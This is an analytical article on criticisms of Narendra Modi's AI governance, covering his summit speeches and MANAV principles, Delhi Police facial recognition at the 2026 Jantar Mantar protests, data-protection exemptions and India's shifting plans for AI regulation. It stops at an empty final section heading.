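# Criticisms of Narendra Modi's approach to AI governance and risk

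## Modi's stated position on AI and who makes India's AI policy

Narendra Modi has been prime minister of India since 2014. In his speeches he gives artificial intelligence (AI) a development-first framing, presenting it mainly as a tool for growth, public services and inclusion, and treating risk as secondary.

Three groups of critics object to the Modi government's approach. Rights groups say that police forces use facial recognition (software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to find likely matches) without an adequate legal basis. Lawyers and policy commentators say that the government keeps changing its position on whether and how to regulate AI. AI safety researchers say that Modi's framing plays down the large-scale harms that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could cause, such as loss of human control over these systems or their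 use in cyber and biological attacks.

These critics object partly to things Modi said himself. Much of the rest is the work of ministries, police forces and state governments, and readers need some knowledge of who runs what in India to judge how much of that work Modi is responsible for.

### The Paris speech

Modi co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and spoke at its opening on 11 February 2025. According to the text on PMINDIA, the prime minister's official website, he began by saying that an AI app can explain a medical report in plain language. But if a user asks the app to draw someone writing with the left hand, he said, it will most likely draw a right-handed writer, because right-handed writers dominate the training data. He said such biases need careful thought.

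He went on to call for a collective global effort on governance and standards that would address risks and build trust. "Governance is not just about managing risks and rivalries," he said; it also means promoting innovation and giving everyone access, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. This has remained the core of his position, which treats risk as one of several parts of governance.

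The risks Modi named in Paris were mostly ones that people already face: biased data, cyber security, disinformation, deepfakes, AI's energy use and job losses. He argued that technology has historically changed the nature of work without eliminating it, and that the answer to job losses is to retrain people. Near the end of his speech he said, "Some people worry about machines becoming superior in intelligence to humans," and answered that humans alone hold the key to their shared future. He called for a sense of responsibility but proposed no measure to address that danger.

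Modi also told the Paris audience that India led in "techno-legal solutions on data privacy". His ministers often use "techno-legal", the Indian government's term for combining legal rules with technical safeguards, such as labels on AI-generated content and tools that detect it. PMINDIA's *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century* (2025) records that the summit closed with a leaders' statement and that Modi announced India would host the next one.

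### The MANAV vision

That next meeting was the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Modi opened it on 19 February 2026 and used the occasion to present five principles under the acronym MANAV, the Hindi word for "human". In the full text of the speech on PMINDIA they run as follows:

- **Moral and ethical systems:** developers must build AI on ethical guidelines.
- **Accountable governance:** "Transparent rules and robust oversight."
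- **National sovereignty:** "Data belongs to those who generate it."
- **Accessible and inclusive:** AI must be a multiplier and not a monopoly.
- **Valid and legitimate:** AI must be "lawful and verifiable".

The third principle has three official wordings. The government's summary of the speech, PMINDIA's *Artificial Intelligence marks a transformative chapter in human history* (2026), has "Data belongs to its rightful owner". An article Modi signed three days later, which narendramodi.in's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reproduces from The Jerusalem Post, has "Respect for national rights over data". Translation may explain the difference between the first two wordings, but the third is a different idea. If data belongs to those who generate it, a citizen has a claim over it, including (on a natural reading) against her own government. National rights over data are a country's claim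 against foreign companies and other states, and they give a citizen no claim against the police. The heading, national sovereignty, fits the third wording best. A critic who quotes the first wording in an argument about surveillance is therefore quoting Modi accurately, but the government could fairly reply that he was talking about foreign control.

The other principles are clearer, and critics often hold the government to them. "Lawful" and "robust oversight" are very close to what rights groups were already asking for. In January 2022, the press reported that facial recognition would help guard the Republic Day celebrations. Project Panoptic, through which the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights organisation, tracks facial recognition, then sent the Delhi Police a right-to-information request. *RTI to Delhi Police on R-Day Facial Recognition* asked which law or rule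 authorised the force to use the technology and whether anyone had assessed the effect on privacy beforehand. The prime minister adopted much the same test as a national principle four years later.

MANAV is not a statute. It sets no penalties, creates no regulator, and gives nobody grounds to take a ministry to court for falling short of it. It is useful to critics because Modi chose the standard himself and has since said that it guides all of India's work on AI. He made that claim at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, according to Prokerala's *PM Modi calls for human-centric AI and Global Cooperation at G7 Summit* (2026). It therefore seems reasonable to judge both Modi and India's ministries by it.

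Elsewhere in the New Delhi speech, Modi compared AI to nuclear power, which can be destructive or useful, and to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the decision to the driver. He asked for authenticity labels on digital content, like the nutrition labels on food, and for AI that is safe for children. He argued that developers should share their code openly because millions of young people could then make it safer. He also said that India has "policy clarity" and sees "fortune" in AI, not "fear".

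Around the time of the summit, Modi made his most detailed remarks on safeguards in an interview with the news agency ANI, published by PMINDIA as *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally*. He proposed a global compact on AI with effective human oversight, transparency, "safety-by-design" (building safety in from the start) and strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Asked how India protects its people from misuse, he cited the country's AI safety institute, its rules on watermarking AI-generated content and its data protection law. He also described an emerging framework for assessing risks to national security and to vulnerable groups, including deepfakes that target women, dangers to children and threats to the elderly. He said he wanted Indians to experience AI as a servant of human dignity, not as "an instrument of control".

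Rights groups can cite that last phrase as another of his own standards. The list of harms matters more to the safety researchers, because nearly every item is a harm people inflict on others using AI, and the list omits systems that act against their operators' intentions.

### The IT ministry and its safety institute

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) handles day-to-day policy on AI. Its minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, is also minister for railways and for information and broadcasting. MeitY wrote the AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, a non-binding framework, and in April 2026 it set up the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy across government. According to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, the group is the top inter-ministerial body on AI. It is to study emerging risks and gaps in regulation, consider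 which laws need amending, and plan for AI's effects on jobs. It will also sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", depending on whether the data, skills and legal framework are ready. A committee of experts advises it.

Existing sector regulators keep their own roles, according to IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, so the group can align their work but they still make the decisions in their fields.

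MeitY issued the group's founding order with Vaishnaw's approval, and the order gives seats to ten people. Vaishnaw is chair, and his junior minister, Jitin Prasada, is vice-chair. The others are the government's principal scientific adviser, its chief economic adviser, the head of the policy think tank NITI Aayog, the top civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs, science and electronics, and one representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. The Home Ministry, which oversees the central police forces and is behind much of the surveillance that rights groups complain about, is not a standing member. Policing is not formally excluded, however, since the group's remit covers AI governance in both the public and private sectors.

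MeitY also runs the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme that gives start-ups and researchers cheap access to computing power and datasets. The safety institute that Modi cited in his interview is part of the programme's "Safe and Trusted AI" strand. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) describes such institutes abroad as testing AI models for risk and developing the science of measuring it. India's version is looser. Under the plan Vaishnaw announced in January 2025, the mission would incubate a "hub and spoke" network, in which universities, research institutes and private partners join a hub and take on projects, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025).

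Official accounts conflict on whether the institute exists yet. Modi told ANI that its launch in January 2025 had created "a dedicated mechanism" for the responsible use of AI. In March 2026, a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described it as already at work. But in October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said the institute's "formal constitution" was still to come. He said that 13 projects were in place under the safety strand and that the mission meant to add more once the institute was set up, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Most likely, the projects are real but the institute is not finished. If so, Modi's description was generous, and since he gave it in his own words, critics can put the discrepancy to him directly and not just to his officials.

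### The Home Ministry and the states

Policing follows a separate line of authority. PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* lists the Home Ministry's responsibilities as internal security, the central police and paramilitary forces, and the union territories. The national government administers these territories itself. Delhi is one of them, and although it has its own elected government, its police report to the Home Ministry.

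The national government cannot deny responsibility for how the Delhi Police use AI. The Home Ministry approved the capital's "Safe City Project", under which the Delhi Police are to run facial recognition on selected street cameras to watch for suspects and criminals. Nityanand Rai, a junior home minister, told parliament this in 2025, according to ThePrint's *Facial recognition system part of safe city project for Delhi*. The ministry has also said that the National Crime Records Bureau, a central agency, would use its facial recognition system only to identify people in the national crime database, Business Insider India reported.

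Most other police officers in India work for the states. The Constitution lists "police" and "public order" as state subjects, and the Home Ministry regularly reminds parliament of it. In March 2021, the ministry told an MP in a written answer that state governments had the main responsibility for modernising police stations (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Smart Police Station Scheme*, 2021). Rai made the same general point about law and order in December 2024 (LatestLY, *Police and public order are state subjects under Constitution*). Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party governs some states and its opponents govern others, so politicians with no allegiance to him may decide whether a state force buys a facial recognition system.

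The ministry's answer is correct as a statement of constitutional law, but it answers less of the critics' case than it may seem to. It does not apply to Delhi, or to central agencies and the databases they build. It also does not explain why there is no national law on the subject, since parliament can legislate on personal data for the whole country and did so with the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023.

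### Modi's own share

Modi can be held personally responsible first for what he has said: the Paris speech, the MANAV principles, and what he chose to stress at a summit his government hosted. He also has a prime minister's general responsibility for the ministers he picks and for the laws his government does or does not bring to parliament. Direct instructions from him on AI are harder to find. *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*, a page on the government portal Vikaspedia, records one. At the opening of the February 2026 summit, he told ministries to look round the accompanying exhibition for uses of AI in their own fields, and the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the ministries, followed up with them. The instruction was about adopting AI faster, but it shows that he has a way to get his requests on AI to the ministries, which weakens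 any suggestion that he is a bystander to their policies.

Modi seldom answers specific criticisms himself. When reporters asked in September 2026 whether India would slow down its AI work, given the alarm among researchers at leading AI companies, unnamed sources in the IT ministry replied. "We are not at the frontier end of it," they said in Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), adding that India had never set out primarily to build frontier models. This is somewhat at odds with the ambition Modi stated in the ANI interview, for India to be among the top three AI superpowers "not just in the consumption of AI but in creation". A country could perhaps reach the top three by building applications, but the officials were describing a more modest project.

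Vaishnaw also speaks for the government on AI regulation. In October 2026 he said he would ask his department for a consultation paper on AI rules, with safety as its main concern, and promised it within a month, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Modi himself addressed a different subject that autumn, raising AI's risks to cybersecurity, investor protection and market integrity in a November message to a meeting of the world's stock exchanges in Mumbai, according to Open Magazine's *‘Trust Will Remain Central’* (2026).

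## Facial recognition, police surveillance and data protection

The rights groups' complaint applies most directly to Modi's government in Delhi, where the police report to the Home Ministry. In July 2026 the Delhi Police used facial recognition on crowds at Jantar Mantar, the capital's traditional protest site, and said they had identified 2,873 people with criminal records. Critics dispute the accuracy of the matches and their legal basis.

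### How a face becomes a police alert

Facial recognition needs photographs of known people, which software converts into lists of numbers representing their faces. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022 lets police collect photographs, fingerprints, iris scans and other "measurements" from convicts and people they arrest. The National Crime Records Bureau can store them for 75 years.

At a protest, cameras film people as they pass. The software finds each face, converts it into a list of numbers, and scores how similar that list is to those of the faces in the database. The police choose a threshold, and any score above it produces an alert. Lowering the threshold flags more wanted people, but also more innocent people who look like them.

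The Delhi Police disclosed in 2022, in answer to an information request from the Internet Freedom Foundation, that they treat a facial similarity score of 80% or more as a positive match. The score is on the software's own scale, so 80% does not mean an 80% chance of having the right person, and its reliability depends on the camera, the light and the age of the photograph. The police added that they may still check scores below 80% against other evidence, so a low score does not necessarily clear anyone.

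An example with invented numbers shows why the threshold matters so much. Police scan 100,000 people, of whom 50 are wanted. The software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 45 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Roughly two in three alerts point to the wrong person, despite the low error rate, because the crowd has about 2,000 innocent people for every wanted one.

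False matches also become more likely as the database grows. If the software has a one in 100 million chance of confusing any two strangers, each innocent passer-by has about a 0.1% chance of a false match against 100,000 stored photographs and about a 1% chance against a million. At the higher rate, a crowd of 100,000 would produce about 1,000 false alerts. An officer who compares the two pictures before acting will catch some of these mistakes, but the Delhi Police do not appear to have published how often officers overrule the software.

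### From missing children to political crowds

The Delhi Police originally bought their facial recognition system to look for missing children, according to *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), a report by the Internet Freedom Foundation and a Washington think tank, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate. Finding children is still the most appealing argument for the technology. In 2018 the women and child development ministry told the Delhi High Court that a four-day trial had matched 2,930 missing children among about 45,000 in children's homes.

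In court, the police put the system's accuracy at 2% in 2018, and in 2019 the ministry put it below 1% and said the software could not reliably tell boys from girls. Children's faces change quickly and software has improved since, so these figures are a poor guide to how well the police can match adults now. But they seem to be the only accuracy rates the authorities have disclosed.

Police soon used the system on adults. The Indian Express reported at the time that on 22 December 2019 police screened people entering a rally that Modi addressed at Delhi's Ramlila Maidan. Protests were under way against the Citizenship Amendment Act, which gives non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries a faster route to citizenship. Police had filmed the protests and used faces from the footage to look for people who might disrupt the rally. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate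 and Internet Freedom Foundation, the newspaper also found that the police kept sets of photographs of "habitual protesters" and "rowdy elements". Protesting is not an offence, so the first label is strong evidence that, in 2019 at least, the police were not looking only for criminals.

Two months later, riots in north-east Delhi killed 53 people, most of them Muslims. Amit Shah, the home minister, told parliament in March 2020 that facial recognition had identified 1,922 people, and that the police had loaded the software with photographs from voter cards and driving licences. Shah defended the software by saying it did not distinguish people by religion or clothing. By February 2021 the police commissioner was giving much smaller numbers: of 1,818 arrests, 137 came from matching faces against police records and another 94 from driving-licence photographs. The technology did help the police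 make arrests, as the government says, but only about one in eight of them, and not every arrest leads to a conviction.

### Jantar Mantar, July 2026

The 2026 protests began after a leak forced the authorities to void the results of the national entrance exam for medical colleges. The Cockroach Janta Party, a movement whose name plays on that of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party, led them. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026), a first-hand account of the protests, describes AI-enabled street cameras, a permanent surveillance tower, drones, and an officer in camera-equipped smart glasses. A police van called Ikshana carried eight cameras and matched faces against police databases in real time.

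According to police sources cited in *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026), police put four units at the main entrances and exits and linked them to the Delhi Police database. When the system recognised a wanted person, it alerted the unit concerned. The sources said that it did not use Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and that police had used similar units at earlier gatherings. The targets included "history-sheeters" and "bad characters", terms for people the police list as habitual offenders. The Pioneer's *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar* (2026) quotes an officer calling the deployment "both a preventive and investigative tool".

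The figure of 2,873 people first came from unnamed officers. They told Hindustan Times that nearly 989 of them were "linked to heinous offences", which the newspaper could not verify (*Police identify 2,873 protesters with ‘criminal backgrounds’*, 2026). Investigators were looking into whether the people on the list had taken part in violence at the site, according to Open Magazine's *Delhi Police identifies 2,873 people with criminal records at student protest sites*.

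On 18 August the police repeated the total in an affidavit to the Supreme Court and said that 92 of the people had links to more than ten cases each. They also told the court that the database covers people accused of serious offences and excludes petty matters such as traffic fines, Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. But by the officers' earlier count, about 1,900 of the 2,873 had no link to a heinous offence. Both statements can be true if "serious" covers many more offences than "heinous", and a list of the qualifying offences would show whether it does.

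The affidavit also said that the system does not "create, generate or maintain profiles of every individual present". That may well be true of the records the police keep. But the cameras cannot process only the faces of criminals, because the software has to analyse a face before it can identify the person. Everyone at the protest who walked past a working unit therefore had their face scanned and compared.

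William Tharien, a student protester, told Inzamam and Kar that police at metro stations were recognising students from footage and detaining them. If so, the police were tracking people with no criminal record. But Tharien is a single witness, and he described officers recognising people by things like their bags, so his complaint is more about filming protesters than about face-matching.

More damaging evidence came out in September. At least 25 of the 2,873 people were already in jail when the system supposedly detected them, according to Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026). Unless the jail records are wrong, the police matched other people to these prisoners' photographs, and any officer who checked the matches missed the errors.

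Twenty-five is under 1% of the total, but a check against jail records can only expose mistakes about people who were in jail. Suppose that one in 20 people in the database was in jail that week and that errors fell evenly across the database. Then 25 impossible matches would suggest about 500 false ones overall. If the share in jail was one in five, the estimate would drop to 125. Nobody outside the police can make a proper estimate without knowing the real share. The finding shows that the list needs checking person by person, but not that it is worthless, since most of the matches would be correct on either assumption.

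The checking matters because the list now has legal consequences. On 1 September the Supreme Court quashed all the police cases arising from the exam-leak protests but let the government proceed against the 2,873 people on the list, Outlook India reports. A falsely matched protester could therefore face prosecution while the cases against others are dropped. An innocent person can contest the match, but the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation point out that Indian criminal cases take years and sometimes decades.

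### Whether any law allows the scanning

In *K. S. Puttaswamy v Union of India* (2017), nine judges of the Supreme Court held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right. The state may intrude on it only if a law permits the intrusion (legality), a legitimate aim requires it (necessity), and the means are proportionate to the aim (proportionality).

The police told the court that their use of facial recognition at Jantar Mantar was a legitimate and proportionate way to keep public order, prevent crime and protect life and property. They also said that the National Crime Records Bureau holds the biometrics lawfully. The 2022 Act gives solid support to this second claim, at least for photographs of people the police have arrested. The Act does not extend to the cameras, because it covers taking measurements from suspects and convicts, and people walking to a demonstration are usually neither.

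A. A. Rahim, a Communist member of parliament from Kerala, makes this argument in a petition to the Supreme Court, reported in The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). He argues that neither the 2022 Act nor the police's standing orders on protests authorise biometric surveillance of people at an assembly. He cites a reply in which the Delhi Police confirmed that they had not done a privacy impact assessment, and says they had earlier described the technology as a tool for tracing missing people and identifying the dead. Rahim wants the court to stop indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful gatherings until parliament passes a law on it, and to give people a way to see and delete their data.

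The government could argue that police need no special statute to watch a public place. A constable may stand at a gate and look out for a wanted man, and a camera arguably does the same job. This is probably the government's best legal argument, and a court might accept it for a short search for a few dangerous fugitives. The argument is weaker for larger searches, because no constable can compare everyone in a crowd with a national archive of faces. The judges in *Puttaswamy* also held that people do not give up their privacy simply by being in public.

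On 13 August the Supreme Court asked the central government and the Delhi Police commissioner to respond to the petition, which it will hear together with earlier ones on the subject, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026). In a separate case before the Delhi High Court, the police denied any illegal snooping and said they had recorded people only to keep order, Mehrotra reports.

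The police have responded to the accusation of mass profiling, but they do not appear to have said publicly which statute permits live scanning of a crowd, why they assessed no privacy risks beforehand, or how the system came to match people who were in jail. Rahim's lawyer, Menaka Guruswamy, also told the court that private companies hold the protesters' data, and no one seems to have publicly replied to that claim either.

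### What the data protection law exempts

A data protection statute might have filled the gap. The Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act 2023 requires organisations to have consent or another lawful ground before they use personal data, to keep the data secure, and to erase it once they no longer need it. Section 17 releases the state from much of this, in three ways:

- Anyone processing data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence escapes most of the duties but must still keep the data secure.
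- The central government can notify a state agency as exempt from the whole Act for processing in the interests of national security, public order or a few similar aims.
- State bodies in general need not erase data when its purpose ends.

Very little of the Act is in force. Under the timetable that MeitY notified in November 2025, the Data Protection Board was established immediately, and a registration scheme for firms that manage people's consent followed a year later. The main duties and section 17 take effect only in May 2027. The police did not need an exemption when they scanned the crowds in July 2026, because the duties from which section 17 would exempt them had not yet taken effect.

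The exemptions in section 17 are strongest on the legality requirement of *Puttaswamy*, because parliament enacted them. But they only lift restrictions and do not give the police power to scan anyone, so section 17 cannot provide the missing legal authority for live facial recognition even after May 2027.

Section 17 is weakly drafted on necessity. Its aims are legitimate and closely follow the grounds on which the constitution already lets the state restrict free speech, but it requires only that an exempt agency act "in the interests of" such an aim. The government enacted this wording even though a committee it had appointed, led by the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna, had drafted a stricter version in 2018 that followed the court's test. That draft allowed processing for state security only under a law passed by parliament, and only where it was necessary and proportionate.

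The full exemption looks hardest to defend on proportionality. The best evidence is in the Act itself, which requires police who rely on the crime exemption to guard the data against leaks but does not require this of an agency with the full exemption. If investigators can do their work while keeping data secure, it is hard to see why an intelligence or public-order agency could not.

Vaishnaw, the IT minister, defended the exemptions in 2023 by asking whether police should need a suspect's consent to investigate, or officials a victim's consent during a disaster. They clearly should not, and Europe's data protection law also has exceptions for such cases. But Vaishnaw was answering an objection about consent. Critics also object to the lack of independent oversight and of limits on how long the state keeps data, and the government has offered much less in response to those objections.

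The Act also amended the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand official records. Officials could previously withhold personal information if it had no bearing on public activity or if disclosure would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, but they had to release it if the larger public interest justified disclosure. The new clause exempts all personal information and took effect in November 2025, a year and a half before most of the privacy duties. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate and Internet Freedom Foundation call it a "blanket prohibition". Vaishnaw replies that information which other laws require officials to publish stays public. A separate clause of the Right to Information Act still allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm.

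"Blanket prohibition" is therefore too strong, but the change does make it easier for officials to refuse requests and puts more of the burden on the person asking. It should matter less for requests about facial recognition systems, since a match threshold or the absence of a privacy assessment is not personal information. Journalists and transparency campaigners have challenged the amendment in the Supreme Court. In February 2026, the court asked the government to respond but did not suspend the clause.

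### The wider case from rights groups

In a report published just before the AI Impact Summit, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation say that Indian police use facial recognition in a "complete legal and regulatory vacuum", without judicial approval or independent oversight. This seems close to right for live scanning but overstated for stored photographs, which the 2022 Act regulates, though permissively.

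Their other main claim is that AI policing will do the most harm to Muslims, castes that the colonial government once listed as criminal, and the poor. The report has no new data and relies on press coverage and academic work. The strongest evidence is an ethnographic study from 2017 to 2019 of the Delhi Police's crime-mapping software, which found that the software's data reflected biases of caste, religion and class and led to overpolicing of areas where vulnerable groups live. Facial recognition could have a similar effect even if the software itself is unbiased. If police arrest members of one group more readily, that group will make up more of the database and appear in more matches, both correct and false. Shah's remark that software cannot see religion does not address this problem. But the two organisations infer the effect of facial recognition rather than measure it, and the police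 have published no figures that would let anyone check.

Some of the examples critics cite are state projects. Maharashtra's chief minister, who is from Modi's party, announced a tool to identify suspected illegal immigrants from Bangladesh by their speech. He put its accuracy at 60% and promised 100% within months. Linguists doubt that such a tool is possible, because Bengali dialects overlap across the border. In Lucknow, police have over a thousand cameras meant to spot women in distress from their gestures. National ministries also use facial recognition outside policing. Since July 2025, pregnant women and mothers of infants have had to pass a face scan to collect government food rations.

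The two groups want a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance and an amended DPDP Act that limits what data the state may collect and keep. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except for narrow purposes, such as finding abducted people, and then only with prior authorisation. A similar rule would still allow the search for missing children that the Indian government cites, but a week of scanning at a protest would be much harder to justify under it.

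Amnesty International went further when the summit closed. In *Global/India*, Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director at Amnesty, said that AI systems in India were "powering a state-led agenda of authoritarian practices". The statement cites two of Amnesty's own investigations. In 2021, Amnesty investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad and estimated that cameras covered more than half the area of two neighbourhoods it mapped. In 2024, it documented an automated welfare system in the state of Telangana that shut thousands of people out of benefits. Both are serious findings about AI in Indian government, but camera coverage doesn't measure how many faces were scanned or how many people were wrongly arrested. Hyderabad is Telangana's capital, and a regional party opposed to Modi's ran the state, including its police, when Amnesty did the 2021 research. Both findings are much weaker evidence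 about Modi's own government than what happened at Jantar Mantar.

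## Changes of course on regulating AI

India's lack of a law on police facial recognition is part of a wider dispute over whether Modi's government has a settled policy on regulating AI. Modi said on 19 February 2026 that India has "policy clarity". In the text of the speech, PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the phrase comes shortly before an invitation to design and develop AI in India, so a fair test is whether a company could have predicted the rules it would face. On that day it probably could, because the government had said for more than three months that India needed no general AI law, and new rules on deepfakes would take effect the next day. But the government had changed its position several times before then, and by July its top IT official was saying that India might need an AI law.

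### Mixed signals in 2023

On 5 April 2023 Vaishnaw told parliament that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*. A few days earlier Sridhar Vembu, head of the software company Zoho, had written to the government asking it to regulate AI immediately.

Two months later Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said the government would regulate AI "through the prism of user harm" (Udayavani, *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm*, 2023). *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India, reports that MeitY had also published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems".

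AsiaGlobal Online's *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* calls this a U-turn. That is a little harsh, since a government can decline to restrict AI's growth and still want to punish particular harms. But companies could not tell whether a law was coming. None of these statements was legally binding, and the Digital India Act had stalled by December 2025, according to Singh's (2025) *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*.

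### The March 2024 advisory

On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent online platforms an advisory, a notice telling them how to comply with existing rules. MeitY complained in *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) that platforms were neglecting their duties under those rules. It also introduced new requirements. Companies could offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only "with explicit permission of the Government of India", as quoted in LatestLY's *Seek nod before launching AI models in India*, and had to warn users that such models make mistakes.

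The Internet Governance Project, a research group, links the advisory to the approaching national election and to an answer about the prime minister that Google's Gemini chatbot had given a journalist.

MeitY demanded a status report within 15 days and warned of penalties, according to the legal publisher SCC Online. But IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding under Indian law. The penalties were for breaking the Information Technology (IT) Act and its rules, which had no licensing scheme for AI models. MeitY might therefore have struggled to enforce the permission requirement in court, though few companies would have wanted to test this just before an election.

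Start-up founders objected to the advisory. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW (2024). Srinivas had a commercial interest, since a permission rule could have delayed Perplexity's products.

On 15 March, the day before the status reports were due, MeitY replaced the advisory. According to Saraf Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries*, the ministry dropped the permission requirement and instead asked companies to label unreliable models. It also widened the range of unlawful content that platforms had to deal with, and still demanded immediate compliance.

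*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the withdrawal as a sign of the government's agility. MeitY did correct itself quickly, but it does not appear to have consulted the industry first, and a week of consultation would probably have produced the same objections. One official told Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's idea. If so, the ministry in charge of AI policy issued a rule that it did not want and could barely enforce.

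### The guidelines and the deepfake rules

On 6 December 2024 an MP asked whether the government planned an AI law. Vaishnaw did not answer yes or no in his written reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), but listed the existing IT rules, the DPDP Act, a committee on deepfakes and an advisory group working on an AI framework for India. Five days later he told the lower house that the government was "open to the idea" of a law but that it would take a "lot of consensus", according to The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024).

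In July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee to draft the framework and told it to draw on existing laws, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. The resulting AI Governance Guidelines came out on 5 November. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate law at this stage "given the current assessment of risks", in the words of a press report that Nilesh Singit reposted. MeitY's instructions made this conclusion the easiest one to reach, though they do not prove that the ministry had decided in advance.

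The guidelines are not binding. On 19 December 2025 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, confirmed to the upper house that they create no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies, and that India did not yet need a "horizontal" law, meaning one that covers AI in every sector. The official release of his statement is nonetheless titled *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (Press Information Bureau, 2025). It is hard to see how a non-binding document could restrict deployment. Any restrictions would have to come from existing laws, and neither of the two Acts that Prasada named, on information technology and data protection, has a category for high-risk AI.

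Binding rules came two months later, on the narrower subject of AI-generated content. MeitY had released a draft for public consultation in October 2025, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026). It issued the final version on 10 February 2026, and the rules took effect on 20 February, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2026). *AI laws and regulation in India*, by the law firm CMS, describes them as India's first binding duties specific to AI.

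The rules apply to "intermediaries", which include social media platforms. These companies must label realistic AI-generated audio, images and video, attach information about its origin, and remove unlawful content within three hours of the authorities flagging it, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. A platform that breaks the IT rules can lose its "safe harbour", its legal protection from liability for what users post.

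The new three-hour deadline covers all flagged content, whether or not AI produced it. Platforms previously had 24 to 36 hours, according to the newspaper explainer *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026). The shorter deadline leaves little time to check whether a satirical video breaks the law, and a platform that risks losing its safe harbour will usually find it safer to remove the video.

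Unlike in 2024, it seems, MeitY consulted on these rules, but the final stage looks hurried. Platforms had ten days between the final text and the start date. On 26 February, six days after the rules took effect, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) appeared in the official gazette to fix, among other things, a reference to the wrong criminal statute. Governments often publish such corrections, so this one is only weak evidence of haste.

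### The turn towards an AI law

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said in December 2025 that a standalone AI law was unlikely at that stage. On 3 July 2026 he told reporters, "We may need to make a new law." He said existing laws had dealt adequately with the first concerns about AI, but new threats were emerging. He gave no timetable, according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026).

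On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Aryan (2026) reports in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* that he said the paper would form the basis for India's AI regulations, but that a law alone could not regulate AI. He also said that industry would have to take the main responsibility for tackling AI's risks, according to the news agency IANS.

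On 23 October he went further, saying that the risks had crossed a "threshold" that now called for legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). By then the consultation paper was due in the "coming weeks". EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI fastest but proposed no duties for them, and that he did not explain what had changed the government's mind.

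By 6 December the paper was about a month late, and Hindustan Times linked the delay to global concern over AI and encryption. MeitY attributed it to developments in advanced AI models. That is plausible, because the models are changing fast and a paper drafted in October could already look dated. But a consultation paper is meant for asking questions, and MeitY could have added new ones. The models will also keep changing, so the same reason could justify a delay of any length.

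The delay may have a more ordinary explanation, which is that the government is slow at producing these papers. A government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and said a second would follow in two months. It had still not prepared one by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). New frontier models hardly explain that delay.

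### How much the reversals matter

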